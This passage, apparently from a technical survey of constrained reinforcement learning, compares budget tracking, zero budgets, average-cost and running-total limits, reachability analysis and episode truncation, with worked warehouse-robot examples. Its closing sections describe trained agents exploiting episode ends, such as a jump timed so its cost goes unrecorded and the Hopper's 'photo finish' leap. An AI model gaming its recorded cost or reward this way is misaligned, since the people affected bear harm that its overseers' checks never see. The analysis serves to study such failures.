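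Subtraction is still popular because it is simple. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several methods that track the remaining budget or the cost so far, including some for limits that must hold at every moment. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the undiscounted version to agents that read their observations as text, and includes the remaining budget in the observation after each turn. The trained agents adapted to budgets and environments that they had not seen in training.

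### Giving each next state its own allowance

Under a limit on expected cost, part of the budget is set aside for branches that the agent may never enter, so past costs alone don't determine how much budget remains. In *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*, Chen and Blankenship (2004) derived Bellman equations in which the agent chooses, at each step, an action and a new cost limit for every possible next state. They proved that the equations have exactly one solution by showing that each update shrinks the error, which is also why ordinary discounted updates converge.

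Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, give a recursion for problems with a fixed number of steps. Its value function V_t(s, w) is the best expected reward from state s at step t if the expected cost from there on may not exceed w. With reward in place of the loss they minimize, and expected cost as the measure of risk, the recursion is

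$$V_t(s,w) = \max_{a,\,w'}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(s', w'(s')\big)\Big\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,w'(s') \le w .$$

Here w′(s′) is the allowance for the next state s′. It must be at least the lowest expected cost achievable from s′, since no policy could stay within a smaller one. Discounting multiplies the sum in the constraint by γ.

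The calculation runs backward from the last step. It first finds the lowest achievable cost from each state, and then the best action and allowances for each combination of state and limit. To carry out the plan, the agent starts with w = d, takes the stored action, observes the next state and sets w to the allowance stored for that state.

The recursion does as well as solving the whole problem at once. If a plan meets the original limit, its expected costs from each next state are themselves a permissible set of allowances. Conversely, if the allowances satisfy the inequality and the agent keeps to each of them, the combined plan meets the original limit.

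Chow and Pavone illustrate the recursion with a machine that needs maintenance. Suppose a working machine has a 5% chance of failing by the next step if the agent services it and a 20% chance otherwise, and that a failed machine incurs a cost of 1. If the agent plans for only one step, it cannot meet a limit below 0.05. It must service the machine if the limit is at least 0.05 but below 0.2, and it can skip the service and save the money if the limit is 0.2 or higher. The value of the starting state is therefore a step function of the limit, and the recursion stores a function of this kind for every state.

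The recursion also works with measures of risk other than expected cost, if the agent applies them one step at a time. One such measure is the expected cost plus the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, counting outcomes below the mean as zero. With this measure, the machine's two thresholds rise to about 0.10 and 0.36, so the agent must pay for the service under limits that previously allowed it to skip the service.

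### The allowance at y

In the discounted example, the allowances at the two next states must satisfy

$$0.9\,\big(0.5\,w_{\text{unlucky}} + 0.5\,w_y\big) \le 1.$$

The unlucky state needs at least 1.6. That leaves

$$w_y = \frac{1/0.9 - 0.5\times 1.6}{0.5} = 0.62.$$

| Method | Budget in the unlucky state | Budget at y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh budget | 1 | 1 | The agent always takes the act, and the expected cost from x is 1.08 |
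| Subtract actual cost | 1.11 | 1.11 | No policy meets the limit |
| Separate allowances | 1.60 | 0.62 | The agent takes the act with probability 7/9, and the expected cost from x is 1 |

An agent that replans at y with an allowance of 0.62 finds the same answer as it did at x. The act costs 0.8, so the agent can't take it every time. Chow and Pavone consider only policies that don't randomize, and an agent limited to those would never take the act. To allow randomization, one can treat the agent's coin toss as another chance event with separate allowances, 0.8 if the result is to act and 0 if it isn't. If the agent acts with probability 7/9, the average allowance is 0.62.

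The allowance of 0.62 corresponds to the modified limit with which Chong and colleagues defended the original plan in Haviv's example. They calculate that limit from a finished plan, whereas the recursion finds the allowances and the plan together. In their other 2015 paper, Chow and Pavone prove that the resulting problem is time-consistent. They also give a formula for the allowances in undiscounted problems:

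$$w_{t+1} = w_t + C^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - C^{\pi}(s_t),$$

where C^π(s) is the expected cost from s under the optimal plan. If that plan expects to use the whole budget, each allowance is simply what the plan expects to spend from that state on. The formula doesn't help to find the plan, because it requires the optimal plan as an input.

Piunovskiy describes another approach, from his 2000 paper with Mao, in which the state is the probability distribution over all ordinary states. After the first step of the example, the agent would plan for the unlucky state and y together, with a joint budget of 1.11, and would again take the act at y with probability 7/9. This approach suits the regulator in the earlier example, who limits a fleet's combined emissions.

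*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a general update rule that covers both subtraction and separate allowances. The new budget may depend on the state, the action, the old budget and the next state. Of these two methods, only separate allowances use the next state.

### Conditions for time consistency

Osogami and Morimura prove that two conditions together are sufficient for a problem to be time-consistent:

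1. If one plan will look at least as good as another in every state at the next step, and better in some state that can occur, it must also look better in some possible state now.
2. A plan that satisfies the constraint now must be certain to satisfy it at every later step.

Expected reward meets the first condition, as do the entropic risk measure from the travel example and many measures that assess risk one step at a time, but variance does not. Chow and Pavone give an example in which a limit on variance makes an agent choose a higher cost to keep the total steady. The agent incurs a cost of 0 or 10 in the first stage, with equal probability, and could then incur 10 in either case. The total would be 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent must incur 20 in the second stage whenever the first-stage cost was 0, so that the total is always 20.

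Budgets on expected cost usually violate the second condition. Separate allowances restore it by adjusting the limit to each state, for example raising it to 1.6 in the unlucky state. A limit that every path must meet doesn't need this adjustment.

An objective must meet the first condition for the problem to be consistent under every possible constraint, and a constraint must meet the second for the problem to be consistent under every possible objective. But a particular problem can be consistent without meeting these conditions. For example, replanning changes nothing if the budget is so large that it never restricts the agent.

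### Requiring feasibility from every state

Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, avoids tracking a budget by having the designer supply a threshold policy whose costs are acceptable. A new policy is permissible only if, from every state, its expected discounted cost is no higher than the threshold policy's. This includes states the new policy may never reach from the start. The limit in each state therefore doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

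To find such a policy, Chang calculates the threshold policy's expected cost J(s) from each state and allows only actions that satisfy

$$c(s,a) + \gamma_c \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s') \le J(s).$$

Taking the action once and then following the threshold policy must cost no more than following the threshold policy from the start. Any policy that uses only such actions is permissible. Choosing among these policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions, and its solution is a single policy that is the best of them from every state.

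However, the test can rule out good plans. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, the threshold policy has an expected cost of 1 from each of two states, A and B. An action in A costs 0.5 and leads to B, where the agent could finish at no further cost. The whole plan would cost 0.5, but the test assumes the threshold policy's cost of 1 from B. The total of 1.5 exceeds the threshold policy's cost from A, so the action is forbidden. The reward found this way is therefore only a lower bound on the reward that permissible policies can achieve. Chang improves the bound by repeating the test with each new policy and any slack it leaves under the threshold. The reward never falls from one round to the next, but the process can stop before it reaches the best policy.

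The choice of threshold policy also sets how much harm is acceptable. The new policy is allowed to take the act at y if the threshold policy always takes it, in which case the expected cost from x is 1.08, but not if the threshold policy never takes it. The original budget of 1 affects the result only if the designer chooses the threshold policy with that budget in mind. Chang reports no experiments, so the loss of reward in practice is unknown.

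### The computational price

Adding a budget to the state multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about. If the warehouse robot subtracts undiscounted costs of 0 or 1 from a budget of 25, each ordinary state becomes 26 states, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 25. With γ = 0.99, every sequence of costs leaves a different remaining budget because the timing of each cost matters, so after 20 steps there are about a million possible values. An algorithm must then round these values or rely on a neural network to generalize across them.

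Ho and colleagues measured part of this drawback with their budget-tracking algorithm. They set the budget so high that it could not restrict any policy, and compared the algorithm with one that ignored costs. On a version of RockSample, with 1,000 seconds each to find a policy, the algorithm that ignored costs reached a reward of 24.0 and the budget-tracking one reached 15.3, even though both could choose from the same policies. The budget-tracking algorithm treats the same situation with two different remaining budgets as two separate cases, so an improvement in one does not carry over to the other. On most of the smaller tasks, it did as well as the other algorithm.

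Separate allowances also make planning harder, because the agent must choose a number for every possible next state. Chow and Pavone acknowledge that this optimization can be large and is generally not convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Chang calls the corresponding calculation in the work that followed Chen and Blankenship "rather problematic".

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) makes the calculation manageable by including a demand for future reward in the state, instead of a limit on future cost. The agent assigns a demand to each possible next state so that the expected total reward meets its current demand, and it minimizes cost. The algorithm then looks for the largest starting demand whose lowest cost fits the budget. Rounding the demands loses a little reward, but it avoids rounding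 the costs, which could exceed the budget.

Even so, a single exact update is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best set of items for a bag of limited capacity. With 100 possible next states and two possible demands for each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. McMahan's algorithm processes the next states one at a time and rounds the running total, which gives a nearly optimal answer in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. It works for policies that don't randomize and have a single limit on either expected cost or the cost of every path, but not for limits on the probability of a violation.

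### Allowances for unlikely branches

Separate allowances will be wrong if the agent's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the unlucky state in the discounted example has a probability of 0.6, but the agent believes it is 0.5. The agent still uses an allowance of 0.62 at y instead of the correct 0.38, so the expected cost from x is 1.09.

The error can be much larger for rare events. In the earlier warehouse example, normal work uses 24 of the 25 permitted steps, so an unusual order that arrives in one episode out of a thousand is allowed 1,024 steps. If such orders really arrive in one episode out of a hundred, the correct allowance is 124 steps. A robot that plans with the first estimate and stays in the zone for its whole shift of 1,000 steps raises the average to 33.8 steps per episode. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) handles uncertain probabilities by planning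 for a set of possible values and including a remaining budget in the state. The method's computing time depends on the size of the enlarged state space.

Even with correct probabilities, the allowance of 1,024 steps would be no safer for the people in the warehouse. A time-consistent agent keeps to its original plan, even if that plan concentrates harm in an unlikely branch. In "squander or save", with a 10% chance of winning, the recursion can give the winner an allowance of 1, and a winner who replans with that allowance again chooses certain bankruptcy. Chow and Pavone cap allowances at the highest cost that could occur in the remaining steps, so the cap never restricts the agent.

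The cave rover also keeps its harmful plan, because separate allowances of 8 and 2 average to its budget of 5. Ho and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the expected cost of the actions taken so far from the budget and requiring the expected future cost to fit within the remainder in every situation the plan can reach. The rover has incurred no cost when it sees the rocks, so its limit is still 5 and it may not go on. Because the method divides by γ, an unused discounted budget still grows.

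Tests of this algorithm found no violations, as expected, because they counted as a violation exactly what the algorithm forbids. The reward results are more informative. The algorithm collected less reward than the method that planned once under an ordinary budget: 11.77 instead of 11.98 in RockSample (5,7), 6.61 instead of 10.78 in RockSample (7,8), and 1.03 instead of 1.61 in Tunnels. Its stricter rule can also exclude every policy, as it does in the discounted example. In the warehouse, the rule would limit the robot to an expected 25 steps in the zone even after an unusual order.

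## Constraints that do not weaken with time, and what they cost

A positive budget always allows some harm, which can be spread over time and over possible futures. If costs can't be negative, a budget of zero closes the discounting gap in theory, because even a very late violation exceeds it. Other constraints avoid the gap by replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average, a limit on the running total, or a test of whether the agent can still avoid a violation.

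### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use a zero budget to express a ban on violations as an ordinary CMDP:

$$\Pr\big(c_t>0 \text{ for some } t\big)=0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]=0 .$$

The two conditions are equivalent only if the cost is exactly zero. A program has to estimate the cost, and it usually allows a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a single violation that is certain to happen passes the test if it comes at step 459 or later. A robot that stays out of the forbidden zone until step 881 can spend the remaining 119 steps of a 1,000-step episode there and still pass. With γ = 0.999 and the same tolerance, any certain violation in the episode would fail the test, since even the last step has a weight of 0.37.

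Rare violations can go undetected at any discount factor. Wagner and colleagues collect 20,000 steps of experience before each update, which is only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 does, and the estimated cost is then zero.

A zero budget also causes trouble for existing algorithms. Those that use a Lagrange multiplier can never lower the multiplier, because the cost never falls below the budget. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent may behave unsafely, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays too cautious.

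CPO, the algorithm that checks the budget at each policy update, has a different weakness. If it can't reach a zero-cost policy in one update, it reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. Wagner and colleagues show this in a small example, adapted here to the warehouse. The robot can enter an aisle and, at the end, turn left for a reward or right into the forbidden zone. Early in training it sometimes turns right, so entering the aisle more often would raise the expected cost. CPO therefore never makes entry more likely, even though the robot could learn to turn left every time. If the robot enters the aisle 10% of the time at the start, it can never get more than a tenth of the best reward.

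At each update, SB-TRPO limits how far the policy may change, estimates the largest cost reduction possible within that limit, and requires only a fraction β of it. With β = 0.75, the value in the main experiments, a cost of 10 that could fall to 6 must fall to 7 or lower. The algorithm uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For finite problems with exact calculations, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best available at that cost.

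In practice, the algorithm mixes the policy change that most improves reward with the one that most reduces cost. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves this mixture practically unchanged, so a late violation could still steer the update if it were the only cost and the algorithm measured it accurately. But with γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts about 3,100 times as much as one at step 900, so earlier violations and sampling noise can easily mask a late one.

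Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a budget of zero. The table shows SB-TRPO's results next to CPO's.

| Task | Episodes without a violation, SB-TRPO | Episodes without a violation, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO | Reward, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 99% | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 77% | 0.43 | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 93% | 0.53 | −1.4 |
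| Point Goal | 68% | 86% | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 82% | 2.1 | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 100% | 860 | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 99% | 49 | −3.8 |

SB-TRPO usually earned far more reward, but its cost stayed well above zero on the harder tasks. In both Goal tasks it averaged 18 per episode, not far below the benchmark's usual limit of 25. None of the other algorithms solved the problem either. On the Push and Goal tasks, the highest share of episodes without a violation was 93%, achieved by CPO in Car Push, where its reward was negative.

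Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and sampling noise, and recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use. The version of SB-TRPO in the table estimates costs directly from completed episodes, so errors in a cost critic can't explain its violations. The results don't show when the violations occurred, so we can't tell how many of them discounting helped to hide. A zero budget was still useful as a target. When the researchers gave the competing algorithms a limit of 15 instead, the agents became less safe on the Circle and Velocity tasks and earned little extra reward.

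### The long-run average

A limit on average cost gives every step the same weight. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, use the example of a wireless sensor that sends as many packets as possible while keeping its average power use within a limit. If it uses too much power for an hour, it can compensate by using less later.

The limit is too weak for accidents, because any finite number of violations averages out to zero. Even violations that never stop can average out to zero. A robot that enters the zone at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on commits 1,000 violations in the first million steps, but its average still falls to zero because the visits become rarer.

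Theorists currently measure learning under an average-cost limit by two quantities, regret and violation. Regret is the reward an agent loses over T steps compared with the best permissible policy. Violation is how far the agent's total cost over those steps exceeds what the limit allows. Aggarwal and colleagues present the following guarantees, shown here without constants and logarithmic factors.

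| Method and type of problem | Regret | Violation | Violation bound for T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns a model, ergodic problem | T^{1/2} | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusts a policy directly, ergodic problem | T^{4/5} | T^{4/5} | 63,000 |
| Learns a model, weakly communicating problem | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} | 10,000 |

All of these bounds shrink to zero per step as T grows, but a total of T^{4/5} or T^{2/3} grows without limit. A guarantee of zero violation also applies only to the total, so a robot can exceed the limit while it is learning and compensate by staying below it later.

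The guarantees also depend on assumptions that exclude much of this late harm. In an ergodic problem, every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, and the influence of the starting state fades quickly. A robot that breaks down for good in an aisle violates this assumption. A weakly communicating problem requires only that some policy leads from any state to any other, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. A permanent breakdown violates this weaker assumption too. Aggarwal and colleagues call weakly communicating problems the largest class for which one can hope for guarantees that cover every case. In 2024, they knew of no method for this class that works without a learned model and brings both regret and constraint violation per step toward zero.

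The zero-violation guarantee also requires a policy whose average cost is below the limit by some margin. No such policy exists if the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, so this kind of average-cost guarantee can't enforce a complete ban on violations.

### A limit on the running total

If a robot may commit 25 violations in its whole working life, a limit on its long-run average can't enforce this. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu instead require the running total to stay within a budget B at every step and on every possible path. For an episode of H steps, the condition is

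$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k\le H\Big)=1 .$$

This constraint limits the undiscounted running total of costs at every step of every episode. If costs can't be negative, the total is highest at the end, so the constraint is the same as a limit on each episode's total cost. The two differ when the agent can replenish a resource, which counts as a negative cost. A car with a 50-litre tank can't burn 60 litres and then take on 20, although its net consumption would be only 40.

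McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof needs only one state and two actions. At each step the agent either takes an item, with a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, or leaves it. Choosing the best policy is then the knapsack problem. Randomizing doesn't help, because for every randomized policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and never has a higher running cost. A limit on expected cost is easier to handle, since the agent can take an item with some probability and a linear program can find the best probabilities. With two or more anytime limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard.

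The problem becomes manageable if the running total can take only a few values. McMahan and Zhu add the total to the state and work forward from zero, keeping only actions that can't push it over the budget, whatever their cost turns out to be. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the enlarged problem. Some states are dead ends. For example, a robot with no budget left may enter an aisle at no cost and find that the only exit crosses the forbidden zone. The method assigns such states a value of minus infinity, so the robot learns not to enter the aisle.

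The number of possible totals depends on the precision of the costs. With costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25, there are 26 totals, but with costs to three decimal places there can be 25,001. The approximate version reduces this number by rounding costs down. If it rounds each cost down by at most 0.001, it underestimates the total for a 1,000-step episode by at most 1, so a robot with a budget of 25 incurs no more than 26.

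In general, this method takes polynomial time to find a policy whose running total never exceeds B + ε, or B(1 + ε) in another version. The policy's reward is at least as high as the best reward under the exact limit, because rounding down never rules out a permissible plan. The guarantee holds only if the largest possible cost is not too large relative to the size of the problem or the budget. A designer who can't accept any excess can plan with a smaller budget, such as 24 instead of 25. The reward is then guaranteed only to match or exceed that of the best policy for 24, which may earn much less than the best policy for 25 because even a tiny cut can rule out a valuable action.

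### Whether the agent can still avoid a violation

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, looks for dead ends of this kind directly. It identifies the states from which an agent can avoid a violation forever. Let g(x) be a safety margin, such as the robot's distance in metres from the forbidden zone, with negative numbers for positions inside it. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as safely as possible:

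$$V(x)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\, g(x_t).$$

If V(x) is at least zero, the robot can stay out of the zone forever. Since the formula takes a minimum and doesn't add anything up, a violation at step 10,000 lowers the value as much as one at step 10. In a deterministic system, where action a leads from x to x′, the value satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_a V(x')\Big\}.$$

The standard way to solve this equation is to divide the state space into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional state needs a million grid points and a ten-dimensional one needs 10²⁰. Learning the value by bootstrapping would avoid the grid, but the update may not converge to the right answer. Suppose a robot stays parked five metres from the zone, so the true value is 5. If the critic's initial estimate is −3, every update gives min{5,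 −3} = −3, and the error never shrinks.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by introducing a discount factor:

$$V_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_a V_\gamma(x')\Big\}.$$

With γ = 0.99, one update changes the guess for the parked robot from −3 to −2.92, and each further update removes another 1% of the remaining error. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that because errors shrink this way, the updates are guaranteed to converge to a single solution.

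However, the solution is no longer the true value. The discount factor again acts as a chance of continuing after each step, so V_γ is the smallest margin before a random end, averaged over when that end might come. Suppose a moving robot stays five metres from the zone until an unavoidable breakdown k steps from now carries it one metre inside. The true value is −1 for any k, but the discounted value is

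$$V_\gamma = 5\,(1-\gamma^k)-\gamma^k = 5-6\gamma^k .$$

With γ = 0.99, this value is positive whenever the violation is more than 18 steps away. At 300 steps it is 4.7, almost the same as for the parked robot. Raising γ to 0.999 gives warning up to 182 steps ahead, and raising it to 0.9999 gives up to 1,823. The error can only make a state look safer than it is, because the smallest margin before a random end can't be lower than the smallest margin over all time.

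Training therefore usually starts with a smaller γ and raises it toward 1. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that convergence requires γ below 1, while accuracy requires it to approach 1. They tested the discounted method on simulated humanoid robots that could fall or, in one task, collide with a moving obstacle. With γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the method classified as safe 49% to 60% of the states that led to a violation.

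Discounting was probably not the main reason for this failure, because a version that also looked one step ahead, but without Fisac's discounting, still misclassified between 47% and 60% of unsafe states. In both versions, information about a violation travels back only one step per update, which Chen and colleagues blame for the errors. Their own method looks ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average, and uses the worst reading along the way. It misclassified 0.2% of unsafe states on flat ground, 6.5% on rough ground and 6.1% in the task with obstacles. On data from a real robot, its error rate was 20% for falls and 31% for collisions, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted method.

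### Discounting without changing the sign

A different formula removes the error in theory. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by its discount weight before taking the minimum. They work mainly with the problem of reaching a target, but the same approach applies to avoiding a forbidden zone:

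$$V(x)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\gamma^t g(x_t).$$

A positive weight can't change the sign of a margin, so the value is negative exactly when the robot can't avoid a violation. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the corresponding update still converges to a single solution. But in an endless run, the weighted margin of a safe robot shrinks toward zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. The robot that will be one metre inside the zone in 300 steps has a value of −0.05 with γ = 0.99. A learned critic would have to distinguish −0.05 from 0, the same difficulty as with a budget of zero.

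*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses discounting to train a backup policy, which steers the system into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe. If the policy gets there in N steps without a violation, the value of the starting state is β^N, where β is the discount factor, and otherwise it is 0. Since N is finite, β^N is always positive, so discounting doesn't change which states count as safe. It also pushes the policy toward the fastest safe route.

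This proof covers deterministic systems. In a random system, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible, and discounting can favor a riskier route. With β = 0.99, a route with a 90% chance of arriving safely in 10 steps and a 10% chance of ending in a violation has a value of 0.81, while a route certain to arrive safely in 50 steps has a value of 0.61.

Even in a deterministic system, the method checks safety by simulating the backup policy from the current state at each step, rather than relying on the learned value. It changes the main policy's action when necessary to keep a safe return possible. With an accurate model, a poorly trained backup policy makes the robot more cautious but not unsafe.

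The experiments used a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor that had to stay below a ceiling. In both tasks, the path the agent was meant to follow deliberately left the safe area. The method had no violations in 10,000 test episodes per task. On the lane task, using a learned backup policy instead of a hand-designed one reduced the typical sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. Without the layer that corrects its actions, the trained quadrotor controller had no safe episodes. Training the main policy took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the quadrotor on one graphics processor, and each decision took less than a millisecond. The method also needs a model of how the system moves and a region that the designer has already proved safe.

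### Learning safety and task performance together

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) combine reachability with an ordinary reward in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a safety value and uses it to cap the value of continuing the task, so a high expected reward can't compensate for a low safety value. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges to the highest reward that a safe policy can earn.

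This doesn't repair the discounting error. The safety value comes from the same discounted equation that Fisac and colleagues use, and Rao and colleagues note that it identifies the safe states correctly only as γ approaches 1. Their proof also assumes that any action that could make a violation unavoidable has a safety value clearly below zero. In the example with a breakdown 300 steps away, missing the last chance to recharge has a safety value of about 4.7 with γ = 0.99, so the assumption fails when harm comes late enough for discounting to make it look small.

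A larger γ makes the assumption easier to satisfy but creates a numerical problem. The proof of the best reward requires the designer to multiply the safety margin by at least

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value that a safe policy may have. For R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K* is about 1,000 with γ = 0.99 and 10,000 with γ = 0.999. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such large factors can make training unstable, and they choose the factor by trial and error.

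The tests covered 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. The method's average cost never exceeded 0.03 per episode, while some competing algorithms had average costs above 1, and one reached 153. In the standard Hopper task, the method earned a reward of 3,267, compared with 1,374 for the best competitor. However, the harms in these tasks are falls and excessive speed, which quickly follow bad actions, so the tests don't show whether the method can prevent harm that comes hundreds of steps later.

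The following table compares the rules as they apply to costs or margins that a program records at control steps.

| Rule | Harm it ignores | Computational price |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost of zero | None in theory; in practice, late or rare violations that estimation error hides | Similar to ordinary constrained training, but with few violations to learn from |
| Limit on the long-run average | Any finite number of violations, and endless violations that become rare enough | A linear program if the transition probabilities are known; otherwise long training, with possible violations along the way |
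| Limit on the running total | Harm within the budget or after the last step | NP-hard to solve exactly; polynomial time if the total may slightly exceed the budget |
| Reachability without discounting | None that the model covers | A grid that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions |
| Reachability with Fisac's discounting | Violations far enough ahead, such as more than 18 steps in the example with γ = 0.99 | No grid, but slower convergence as γ approaches 1 |
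| Reachability with sign-preserving discounting | None in theory; in practice, late violations whose values are close to zero | No grid, but a critic that must be very accurate near zero |
| Simulated return to a safe region | Harm that the model does not predict | Training a backup policy, and a simulation at every step |

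## How the end of an episode hides later harm

Every rule so far depends on recorded costs, and in training the recording stops when the episode ends. If the warehouse robot breaks down at step 1,050, a 1,000-step episode does not record the breakdown, so the robot satisfies a budget of zero, a limit at every step and a limit on the running total. What the algorithm learns then depends on its assumptions about the time after the last step.

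### Termination and truncation

An episode can end because of the state the agent has reached or because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks that reports these two events separately. The first, termination, usually means that the agent has succeeded or failed. The second, truncation, is an arbitrary cutoff after which the process could have continued.

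The difference matters when the critic learns from the last step. Written for cost, with s′ as the state after the step, the target toward which the algorithm moves its estimate is

$$y = \begin{cases} c & \text{at termination,}\\ c+\gamma V_C(s') & \text{otherwise, including truncation.}\end{cases}$$

After termination nothing more can happen, so the future cost is zero. After truncation, the critic's estimate for s′ stands in for the costs that the episode was too short to record. A program that treats a time limit as termination sets all later cost to zero. If the robot is in the forbidden zone at the last step and would stay there forever, the correct target with γ = 0.99 is 100, but the program computes 1.

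The error also affects earlier steps. Suppose the robot spends the whole episode in the zone and the critic doesn't know the time. With episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, one update in 1,000 has a target of 1 and the rest have a target of 1 + 0.99V, where V is the critic's estimate. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999V, which is 91 instead of 100. With episodes of 200 steps, it settles at 67. With 200 steps and γ = 0.999, it settles at 167 instead of 1,000. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that conflicting targets for the same state leave the critic with an inaccurate average.

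The choice of target also changes the learned behavior. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car racing a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, the car may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the car has to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending, and some software still doesn't. Zehnder (2026) notes in *rl-triton* that the training library PufferLib has only one flag for the end of an episode and no way to supply a value for what would have followed. Even with separate flags, a programmer can easily use the wrong state. Training programs often store episodes one after another, so the entry after a truncated step is the start of the next episode. For the warehouse robot, the critic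 would then forecast the future of a robot with a full battery.

Termination can also hide harm that continues after the robot's work ends. A designer may reasonably treat a breakdown as termination, because the robot will earn no further reward. If it breaks down in the zone and a technician needs 600 steps to remove it, the true cost is 600 but the recorded cost is 1. The designer could add the missing 599 to the last recorded cost, or set future reward to zero for the reward critic while still counting future cost for the cost critic.

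### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the effect of a time limit with a two-state problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps. Jumping with m steps left afterwards gives a total reward of 1 − m, so the best policy is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one.

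If the trap gives a cost of 1 per step instead of a negative reward, the results for an episode with steps numbered 0 to 999 are as follows.

| Step of the jump | Reward | Recorded cost | True cost over the 1,000 steps after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 974 | 1 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 999 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

A jump at step 999 has a recorded cost of zero, so it satisfies even a budget of zero. No value of the Lagrange multiplier λ can penalize it, because λ multiplies that recorded cost.

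The late jump would be harmless if the world really ended with the episode, as in a video game that resets. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that last a fixed time from tasks that have a time limit only for training. But even a task that lasts a fixed time can cause harm after it ends. The robot's shift may end at step 1,000, but if it has parked in the zone, it will be in the way of people on the next shift.

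To jump at the right step, the agent must know how much time is left. Otherwise state A looks the same at step 5 as at step 999, and under a budget of zero the agent can only stay there. Hiding the remaining time could therefore prevent the jump, but it may also make the agent learn less well. Pardo and colleagues found that giving the remaining time to PPO, a common learning algorithm, improved its performance and stability on several simulated control tasks. An agent may also infer the time from other observations, such as the distance it has covered or, in the warehouse, the battery charge.

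Last-moment behavior also appeared in one of these control tasks, the one-legged Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it in 300-step episodes, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The leap gains some distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. The agent that was not given the remaining time did not learn to leap. The experiment had no cost signal, but a cost for falling would not have discouraged the leap, because the fall would come after the last recorded step.

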